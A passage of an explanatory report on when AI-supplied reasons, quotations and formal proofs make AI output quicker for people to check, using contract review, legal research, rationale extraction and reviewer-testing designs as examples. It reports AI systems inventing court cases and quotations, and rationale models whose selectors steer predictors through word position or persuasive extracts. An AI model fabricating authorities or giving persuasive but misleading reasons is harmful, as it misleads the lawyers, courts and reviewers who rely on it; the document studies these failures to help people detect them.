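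These savings are far smaller than the drop from 40 minutes to 4 assumed for the supply contracts. One reason may be that when the tool can't find something, such as proof of who owned the debt, the user still has to search the file to confirm that it isn't there. The trial compared the tool with no AI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the quotations and how much from the recommendations.

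An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), which Worledge and colleagues summarise, gave 206 law students legal complaints to read with either AI highlights or AI summaries. Highlights cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is possibly because highlights direct readers to the original words, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the original.

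*JudgmentLens* (2026) organises a court judgment into key points and links each one to its source. Sixteen participants took an average of 10.4 minutes to work through a judgment with it, compared with 14.7 minutes with a plain PDF. The estimated time saved is uncertain, ranging from 0.9 to 7.6 minutes. One participant complained that a link could open several related passages, all of which they had to read.

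Loose highlighting like this can cancel out the time saved, because a model that highlights an entire document is certain to include the right passage but leaves the reader with just as much to read. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a test in which two smaller language models had to mark the parts of Wikipedia articles that made them relevant to a query. One tended to mark too much. Some of the marked text also didn't appear in the article at all. Software can catch that by searching the document for the quotation, but a person has to decide whether a genuine quotation justifies the label. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts disagreed with the passages that software had picked out to explain the outcomes of human rights cases.

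### When the citation points outside the file

Quotations in document review come from a file the lawyer already has, but a legal research answer cites court decisions from elsewhere. A citation shortens the check only if the decision exists and supports the claim, and it is far easier to check that the decision exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. One version compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Another kind of tool, a citator, shows whether a later court has overturned a decision. The lawyer still has to read the decision to learn whether it supports the claim, and no database can detect that a brief has conceded something the client didn't need to give up.

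The best-known error rates come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research products in 2024. These products used *retrieval*, meaning they searched a database of real legal sources before answering. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), they still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if its source didn't support it. Many of these answers therefore cited real decisions and would have passed a lookup tool, which only checks that a cited decision exists.

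The products have changed since then, but newer tests measure different things, so they don't show how far that rate has fallen. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders in New Jersey asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions, with a small set of relevant briefs for it to draw on. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including a failure to address nuances of legal context. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models did well on settled Indian contract law but gave wrong answers with high confidence up to 31.7% of the time where statutes had changed. An outdated answer may come with a real citation that was once correct.

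The most recent result comes from October 2026, when the testing company Vals AI ran a benchmark of longer assignments created by Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. The best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). In Harvey's own tests of AI-written briefs, which Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A failed task may be mostly correct, but a reviewer who expects about three tasks in four to contain some fault, without knowing where, has to read a lot to find the faults.

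### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers skip even the easy step of looking up the cases an AI cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them both and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Searching for any of the made-up decisions would have shown that it didn't exist.

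Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

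The pace of new cases has slowed. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. A larger problem is that the database includes only errors somebody noticed. It is easy to prove that a cited case doesn't exist, but a real case that doesn't support the argument may go unnoticed unless the other side reads it.

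Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of what the cases said. A text search could find the invented quotations, but the lawyer would have had to read the cases to fix the descriptions.

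Encountering AI errors may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a survey of 380 Indian law students, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, perhaps because they now expected more errors. But the students reported their own habits, and careful students are also more likely to discover fabrications.

### Does checking cancel the gains?

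Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers often gain next to nothing from AI once they have checked its work properly. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI models have no understanding of whether what they write is true.
2. They don't reveal how they reached an answer, so a lawyer can't inspect the working.
3. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so they have to stand by everything they submit.
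4. They must therefore verify AI output manually and exhaustively.
5. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the cost of verification.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI, which is the efficiency gained minus the cost of verification, will often be negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis.

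The third premise is secure. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which also concerned fictitious authorities, the English High Court accepted that lawyers may use AI but insisted that they independently verify its output. The fourth premise is stricter than professional rules generally are. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the rules refer to careful review, independent judgment and verification in proportion to the task. That would let a lawyer check an internal summary lightly and a court filing thoroughly. But the paper adds that lawyers have little evidence of when their tools fail, so they can't easily tell how much checking is proportionate.

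The second premise matters less when the answer cites its authority. A lawyer who has read the cited decision and seen that it supports the point doesn't need to know how the AI found it. The fifth premise rests on a confusion between whether a check is needed and how long it takes. Higher stakes are a reason to check every citation in a brief, but they don't make each citation slower to look up.

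Slaw's critique of the paradox argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI moves the checking to a different point in the work without creating a new duty. This is a strong point about research, because a lawyer has to read the decisions in a brief whoever found them, and that reading shouldn't count against the time AI saves. The critique also faults Yuvaraj for giving transactional lawyers a single paragraph, relying on dated studies of hallucination, and offering no studies of practitioners or timings of their work. It says that a decent first draft saves meaningful time, but it has no timings either.

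A practitioner replying to the critique points to two kinds of extra work that AI does create. A lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which would never happen with a textbook citation. Lookup tools have shortened this search, although a lawyer may still have to look elsewhere for a citation missing from the database. The practitioner also argues that lawyers have to check for what the AI left out, but lookup tools don't help with this.

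Randomised trials provide some of the timings that both sides lack. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with AI were much faster on every kind of task, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a later trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested newer tools. Each of 127 law students did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent, a commercial tool that retrieves legal sources. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that quality improved in four of the six.

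Gains this large are hard to reconcile with a net value that is "often negligible". They already account for the students' checking, because the researchers timed the whole task. But the students decided how much to check, and they had no client or judge to answer to. They risked lower marks for a false citation rather than the loss of their licence. The trials therefore show that AI saves time after the checking that students choose to do, whereas Yuvaraj's claim is about the checking that a court would expect.

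The default judgment trial comes closer to testing that claim, because the students' whole task was to check whether a file met legal requirements. They were faster and more accurate with AI, so the paradox did not hold for that task. But this was a favourable case, because the requirements were fixed in advance and all the evidence was in the file, while a research question can involve any area of law.

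Evidence about practising lawyers is thinner. In a field study by Chien and Kim (2024), cited in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), legal aid professionals had access to AI tools for a month, and 90% of those who responded said they had become more productive. Such self-reports can be wrong, since the software developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Tan and colleagues (2025) found substantial time savings when intellectual property lawyers used AI to check compliance with dataset licences, but they tested only four lawyers and didn't measure the change in accuracy.

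Nobody has yet timed practising lawyers on work they are about to file. For now, the paradox looks wrong as a general rule but plausible for certain questions. It is most plausible when a lawyer asks whether any decision goes against the client and the AI reports none, because the lawyer can confirm that only by repeating the search.

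## Which kinds of reasons make an output quicker to check

A lawyer can check a cited clause in minutes, but the heatmaps in the mammogram experiment left radiologists to judge the image for themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the difference by arguing that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most research on explanations has tried to show how a model reached its answer, which may not help anyone find out whether the answer is right. The thesis covers cases where an AI recommends something and a person decides, whereas engineers debugging a model may well need to know how it works.

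### Slow to find, quick to check

Their example of a useful explanation is a route drawn through a maze. Finding a way out means trying corridors and backing out of dead ends, while checking a given route takes time in proportion to its length.

Fok and Weld compare this with the class of problems called NP in computer science. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a method that finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a given colouring by looking at each connection once. The comparison with mazes is loose because computers also solve mazes quickly, so it describes only the effort that mazes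 take a person.

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If one colouring breaks the rule, another may still work, and a route that hits a wall does not show that the maze has no way out. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. A "no" sometimes has a different kind of certificate. In a maze, it would be an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit, which a person could trace as easily as a route.

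Verification can also be partial. A drawing that shows 90% of the route still saves most of the search. But a small change to the question can make a good explanation useless. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would solve this. That seems optimistic, because a person could compare the three routes but would still have to trust that each was the shortest.

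### How well the thesis fits past experiments

Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies, on tasks from income prediction to trivia questions. They asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. The team did so in all five tests where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the 24 tests where the explanations did not, the team beat both the person and the AI only three times, and in those three tests, teams that saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores did too.

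The split is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public. Two of the studies gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions on long texts. The table classifies the one with interactive rationales, where the team succeeded, as allowing verification, and the one where the team failed as not allowing it. Interactivity may well explain the difference, but the test would be stronger if people who did not know the results had sorted the studies.

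Later work supports the negative half of the thesis. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, although the AI was right about 76% of the time.

The word "only" is harder to defend. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values an explanation by how much it adds to what a person already knows, and reanalyses two earlier experiments that way. In one, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, a task where Fok and Weld say explanations do not allow verification. In the other, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little to what readers had already seen. The two accounts measure different things,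 since a person can do better with an explanation and still do worse than the AI alone. An explanation can evidently help somewhat without letting anyone verify the answer, but it is then unlikely to make the person a useful check on the AI.

Where people can verify, even a poor AI is worth having. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the person can always recognise its right answers, and the person working alone is right in a share *h*, the team's accuracy is

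p + (1 − p) × h

Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person who is 80% accurate without the AI would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% with it, and the person who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same two people would reach 98% and 95%.

The formula assumes that people do as well on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest. If the AI succeeds only on images that the first person would have got right anyway, that person stays at 80%. Fok and Weld use the example to criticise a common way of judging human-AI teams, counting how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Both people in the example accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, yet one of them still gets 45% of the images wrong. Low overreliance does not guarantee good decisions,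 because somebody still has to replace the rejected answers.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

A confidence score is the least informative reason an AI can attach to an answer. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), it is useful to the extent that the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A reviewer can then start with the low-confidence answers, but still has to work out each one from scratch because the score contains no reasoning to check.

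*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) shows a limit of such sorting. Out of 1,898 parts of exam answers, the AI graded 1,724 with high confidence and did not flag them for review. In 87 of these, or 5%, its mark differed from the official one by more than a point. An examiner would have to mark all 1,724 again to find those 87.

A *feature-based explanation* highlights the words or other parts of the input that most influenced the answer. This shows the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer must still work out whether those parts support the answer and whether the rest of the input points to a different one. How much work this takes depends on the question, as two examples from Fok and Weld show. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, the reviewer only needs to read that sentence. If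 the question is whether a film review is favourable, the AI may highlight warm praise for the special effects in a review that goes on to call the film terrible, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the review too.

The film review is an example of a wrong answer with a plausible reason. An answer can also be right when the highlighted words are irrelevant. A reviewer who notices this may reject the correct answer, and one who keeps an open mind still has to check the answer from scratch. Highlights do sometimes make an error obvious, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but marks something outside the lung.

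*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested when highlighted words help. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. An AI suggested a profession and was right for 14 of the 19 biographies. About half the participants also saw which words counted most for and against its suggestion. The researchers judged a biography more difficult the more people working without the AI disagreed about the person's profession.

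On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with fewer wrong suggestions, but the benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and vanished for the hardest. In the maze experiments, the highlighted route helped most clearly in the hard mazes. The two tasks are hard in different ways. A hard maze takes longer to solve, but anyone who follows the right route can see that it is right. A hard biography fits more than one profession, and highlighting the word "patients" does not help a reader tell a surgeon from a physician. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people could verify the AI only where they could easily have answered for themselves.

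The pattern was statistically significant for agreement with wrong suggestions but not for accuracy, and it rests on only 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Even on the easy ones, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people without AI did.

### Passages that the model had to rely on

Researchers usually produce highlights like these with a second method that estimates, after the fact, which words mattered. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the choice of words into the model instead. One network, the *selector*, reads the whole text and picks out some of the words. Another, the *predictor*, receives only those words and has to give the answer. (They called the two networks the generator and the encoder.)

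They trained the pair on beer reviews in which drinkers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. Nobody showed the networks which passages to select. Training simply minimised a cost for each review:

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

A break is a place where the selection starts or stops, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily length and breaks count. The first term rewards selections that are enough to predict the rating, and the other two reward short selections made of whole phrases. For a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

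Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each quality. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, or about 20 words in an average review of 145, and 96% of the selected words came from the marked sentences. For the feel of the beer in the mouth, only 80% did. The selections were mostly on topic, but the test didn't measure whether a reader could use them to spot a wrong rating.

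The design guarantees that words outside the selection cannot have influenced the predictor, a property that *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls "certification of exclusion". But the selector has read the whole text and can signal the answer through its choice of words. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes networks that learned to select the first sentence for one class of document and any other sentence for the other class, so the predictor could tell the class from the sentence's position, regardless of its content. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the selector chose only a full stop as the rationale for a favourable beer review.

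Liu and colleagues also showed how easily a predictor learns from noise. A predictor they trained on random snippets containing 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. One trained on full reviews reached only about 58% with the same snippets, so the snippets contained little real evidence. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and in ordinary training it would have rewarded the selector for supplying more of them.

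Later methods try to close these gaps:

- Yu and colleagues (2019) required a rationale to contain all the relevant evidence as well as enough of it, according to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025). A second predictor sees only the words left out, and training pushes the selector to leave it nothing useful.
- Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the parts separately. One model scores the words, a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a new predictor learns from those extracts alone.
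- Liu and colleagues added an attacker that searches each text for meaningless patterns that would push the predictor to the wrong answer. The predictor then learns to treat those patterns as uninformative.

None of this has made the method dependable. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that versions built on pretrained language models often select poor passages. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes another fault, the "dominant selector", which in effect determines the answer and then selects words that will lead the predictor to it. A human reviewer who reads only the extract is in the predictor's position and can be misled in the same way. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the passage supports the answer and also consider what the rest of the document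 might add. The second predictor of Yu and colleagues is meant to address this problem, but it can reduce the risk only to the extent that it detects evidence.

### Explanations in prose and quotations from sources

Unlike an extract, a free-text rationale can connect several pieces of evidence, but it also gives the reviewer more to check. The reviewer has to compare each factual claim with the source, then decide whether the claims, if true, together justify the answer. A direct quotation shortens the first step, because the reviewer can search the source for the exact words.

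In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people evaluate answers that ranged from lists of source snippets, through quotations and paraphrases, to free rewriting with added claims. Readers only have to make sure that a quotation is not out of context, but with a paraphrase they must also check that the rewording has not changed the meaning. Participants took up to three times as long to verify the cited information in the freest answers as in the most literal ones. They also found the freer answers up to 200% more useful, so a company that lets users choose the format may end up with the slowest one to check.

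Quotations may also work better without the AI's commentary. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged, at Google DeepMind's request, whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A fact-checking AI had researched the same sentences, and the key results are for the 280 on which it was least confident. Some workers saw only its search results and the quotations it had chosen, without its verdict. Where the hidden verdict was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped workers more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

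Even with the quotations, the workers had to decide whether a source was trustworthy and whether it covered the whole claim. In a later round, when the workers had more practice and did better without help, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy.

### Showing that a contract has no restriction

A quotation can prove that the supply contract contains a clause, but not that it lacks one. If the AI quotes a clause that forbids assignment without consent, the lawyer can find it and confirm that the restriction exists without reading the other 79 pages. But another clause might make an exception for the sale of a whole division, so a lawyer who needs to know whether the restriction blocks this particular sale must also search the rest of the contract for exceptions.

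When the AI reports that a contract does not restrict assignment, it has no clause to quote as proof. It could help to list every clause in the contract with its number, its opening words and a short note on why it does not restrict assignment. Like the unbroken wall in the maze, the list fails as proof if it has a gap. Ordinary software can look for gaps by comparing the list with the contract's numbering. The lawyer can then read in full only the clauses that might matter, such as those on change of ownership, subcontracting and termination, and any with a vague heading such as "General".

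The list is still weaker than a certificate. The lawyer relies on the AI's note for every clause they skip, so they will miss a restriction in a clause that the AI describes as dealing with payment. They can check the notes' accuracy by reading a random sample of the skipped clauses, and they can search the whole text for words such as "transfer" and "consent".

A clause list could still save a lot of time. Suppose the AI reports a restriction in 60 of the company's 100 contracts and none in the other 40. Checking 60 quotations at 4 minutes each takes 240 minutes, and reading the other 40 contracts in full at 40 minutes each takes 1,600, for a total of about 31 hours. If a clause list cut the time for each of those 40 to 12 minutes, the total would fall to 12 hours. The 12 minutes is an assumption a company would have to test, and neither total includes redoing contracts where a quotation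 turns out to be wrong. In both cases, most of the time goes on the contracts the AI has cleared for transfer, where a mistake would do the company the most harm.

### Step-by-step derivations

If an answer follows from known facts by calculation or logic, the AI can set out every step. The reviewer then has to check that the starting facts are right, that each step follows from the ones before, and that no step is missing. One undetected mistake can make the answer wrong, so longer derivations take more work to check.

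The layout of the reasons affects how quickly and accurately people check them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long. If a solution was wrong, participants had to identify the faulty step. Those who read the steps as ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors and averaged 64.7 seconds per problem. Those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, with each quantity linked to the ones it came from, detected 85.6% and averaged 57.9 seconds. A step-by-step layout with coloured highlights and a layout resembling computer code fell in between.

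Readers of plain text missed about a quarter of the errors in problems meant for schoolchildren, even though they could see every step. They were also watching for errors, since 450 of the 500 solutions in the study's collection contained a planted one. Someone checking the work of an AI that is nearly always right would probably miss more. The study had no group that saw only the final answers, so it does not show how much time the steps saved compared with solving the problems from scratch.

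### Proofs that a computer checks

People don't have to check the steps of a formal proof, because a program does. The proof is in a language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result is just as certain if the proof is too long for anyone to read or if an AI wrote it.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts how an internal OpenAI model solved a problem in May 2026 that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, refuting Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI first sent the proof to independent mathematicians. Less than a week after the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had used its own AI system to translate the whole proof into Lean.

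Two mathematicians then looked at what the computer had verified. One describes the result in a post quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The formal statement was that the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture exists if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. The theorem is established, so the counterexample stands. But the Lean proof assumed the theorem, and someone who had heard only that the result had a Lean proof would not have known this.

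People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A mistake in a definition can make a theorem trivial, for instance if no object meets its conditions. They also need to know which axioms the proof relies on, since an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Both checks take much less work than reading a proof. noze describes a release of ten results with a file that lists the twelve main statements, where to find each one and the axioms it uses. A person checking the translation reads twelve statements instead of 249 pages, but needs to be an expert to do so.

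No such proof is available for the supply contract. Somebody would first have to translate 80 pages of legal English into formal rules, and checking that translation would take longer than reading the contract. People could also still dispute some of the meaning, such as whether a merger counts as an assignment.

### Answers that no reason can settle

For some questions, the evidence does not determine the answer. An AI may tell a parole board that a prisoner is likely to reoffend, and give the prisoner's age and five earlier convictions as reasons. The board can verify both facts but still cannot verify the prediction. Fok and Weld point out that such factors are only correlated with reoffending and that nobody can predict a person's future perfectly.

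Waiting for the outcome does little to check a single prediction. If the AI puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 70% and the prisoner never reoffends, the estimate may still have been sound. Fok and Weld make the same point with two loan applicants with identical forms. If one repays and the other defaults, the same advice turns out right for one and wrong for the other. People can test predictions like these only in bulk, for example by checking whether about 70% of the released prisoners with that score reoffended. In an individual case, reasons can reveal a factual mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but a reviewer who finds no mistake has not confirmed the prediction.

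In a parole experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations of the AI's fairness made no clear difference to how often people agreed with its recommendations. The 48 participants agreed 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a large drop would not have shown that people had become better at catching its errors.

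### Must a reason be faithful if people can verify it?

A reason is *faithful* if it reports what led the AI to its output. Jain, Pinter and colleagues designed their method to guarantee faithfulness. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument for it afterwards. Such an argument is unfaithful, but it is still useful if it lets a listener confirm the answer. A printout of every weight in a large statistical model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check the model's output.

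Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, defend faithful explanations in medicine. They accept that an invented justification could in principle help a doctor think through a recommendation, but they object that doctors and patients can't reliably tell a sound argument from a subtly flawed one, especially under stress or when they already agree with the conclusion. They compare an AI that writes justifications for another model's advice to a rhetorician whom a doctor employs to defend every decision. Because the rhetorician can argue convincingly for anything, a convincing argument is no evidence that the decision is right. They add that if a model has a proven record of accuracy, its actual grounds are part of a process that works, while an invented argument has no such record.

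A persuasive but wrong reason is dangerous only to a reader who cannot fully check it. However well the reason is written, a reader can see that a route runs through a wall or that a contract lacks the cited clause. Fok and Weld are therefore right that the origin of a reason does not matter when it is a certificate, which the reader can check in full. A lawyer who has read clause 14.2 does not need to know how the AI found it. But a doctor can test an argument for one treatment over another only in part, so the worry that Lim and colleagues raise is justified in that case. Faithful explanations would not remove this worry entirely, since a model's real grounds can also be persuasive and wrong.

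Sometimes the person checking an output needs to know what the AI based it on. A parole board, for example, may need to know whether the AI counted a prisoner's gender against them. Jain, Pinter and colleagues point out that without faithful explanations, nobody can tell whether a model uses such features. A list of the prisoner's convictions could be accurate, relevant and easy to verify, and still leave the board not knowing whether gender had decided the case.

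## Testing whether the reasons help reviewers or only persuade them

Some reasons help reviewers catch wrong answers, while others only make every answer more convincing. Both kinds can seem equally useful to reviewers, but a company can tell them apart by testing reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. Suppose the company with the supply contracts is considering a tool that adds a paragraph of reasoning to each answer. To test the tool, the company needs reviewers and a set of old contracts they have never seen. Experienced lawyers must have already settled the assignment question for each contract by reading it in full.

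### Three conditions, the same cases

Each reviewer works through three batches of contracts, one with no AI answers, one with the AI's answers alone, and one with the same AI's answers and reasons. The batches rotate among the reviewers so that every contract appears in all three conditions but nobody reads the same one twice. The company records each final answer, how long it took and how confident the reviewer was.

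The batch without AI shows how accurate and fast people are on their own. The company also needs the batch with answers but no reasons, because an answer alone can sway people, and only a comparison with that batch can isolate the effect of the reasons.

The order of the conditions should vary too. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians made the same estimates in three stages, with a model's predictions added in the second and explanations in the third. Their confidence rose across the stages, but adding explanations didn't significantly change their reliance on the model or their trust in it. Some may have felt surer only because they were doing the task for the third time.

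### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the reviewers judge 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 80. Adding reasons to the AI's answers raises the share of right answers they accept from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 65%.

| | Bare answers | Answers with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
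| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 83 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 35% |

The team's accuracy rises by five points, but its catch rate falls by 15 points. A manager who saw only the accuracy would buy the tool, although the reviewers accept three more wrong answers. They also reject eight fewer right answers, which saves 8 × 40 = 320 minutes if every rejection leads to a full reading of the contract. At the 6,000 minutes assumed earlier for each missed error, the three extra ones add 18,000 minutes.

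The accuracy figure also depends on how many wrong answers the testers include. If the AI is right in a share *p* of the cases, the reasons change accuracy by

10p − 15(1 − p) percentage points

This is a gain of 5 points when the AI is right 80% of the time, no change at 60%, and a loss of 2.5 points at 50%. The same reviewer behavior could therefore make the tool look good or bad, depending on how often the AI is right. The company should report separately how often reviewers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, then combine the two rates using the error rate it expects in its own work.

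Higher acceptance of both kinds of answer doesn't prove that the reasons only persuaded people. Psychologists separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Their usual measure of the former is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In this example, d′ rises from 1.04 to 1.26. If the normal curve is a fair description of these reviewers, the reasons helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones and also made them readier to accept both. They could then keep their old catch rate of 50% by being stricter, and still accept about 90% of the right answers.

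If the reasons only persuaded reviewers, d′ would stay at 1.04. Reviewers who accepted 95% of the right answers would accept about 73% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy would still rise from 78% to about 81%, because they had been rejecting too many right answers. Reasons that carry no information can therefore improve overall accuracy.

### Enough wrong answers, and two further controls

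To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35%, the company needs about 170 decisions about wrong answers in each condition, and more if the same few people or contracts supply most of them. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, that means about 850 decisions in total per condition. The testers can include a larger share of wrong answers to save time, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes may grow more suspicious than they would be at work.

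The company should also score the AI on its own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that on average people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the example above, someone who accepted every answer unread would have been right 80% of the time, more often than the reviewers who saw answers without reasons.

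Another control is to give some reviewers reasons that do not belong to the case. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind. The researchers shuffled the factors in an AI's explanations of its insulin doses, had experts check that none of the results was plausible, and showed them to doctors in ten cases without warning. In the contract test, the equivalent would be attaching the reasoning for one contract to the answer for another. If reviewers accept as many answers with the swapped reasons as with the real ones, the presence of reasons is persuading them rather than the content.

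Researchers seldom run even the simplest version of such a test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 of them, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. Ashley Suh, one of the researchers, had expected 30% to 40%. The 0.7% somewhat overstates the problem, because most of the papers made no claim about people. But about half of the papers that claimed their methods were interpretable to humans had not tested them with people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes a similar gap in medicine, where studies of language models mostly score the diagnoses and neglect how the accompanying explanations affect doctors.

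### Do written reasons help people answer?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested free-text rationales from GPT-3 and two smaller language models. Five people answered each question before and after reading a rationale, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They called a rationale useful if the majority changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and not useful if the majority was wrong after reading it. If the majority was right both times, they drew no conclusion.

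On a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, 18% of the rationales were useful and 35% were not. On a set of science questions, 15% were useful and 55% were not. A rationale counted as "not useful" if it misled people or if they were already wrong and stayed wrong, so these figures don't show whether the rationales did more harm than good. They also understate the benefit, because a rationale could count as useful only if people had started with a wrong answer.

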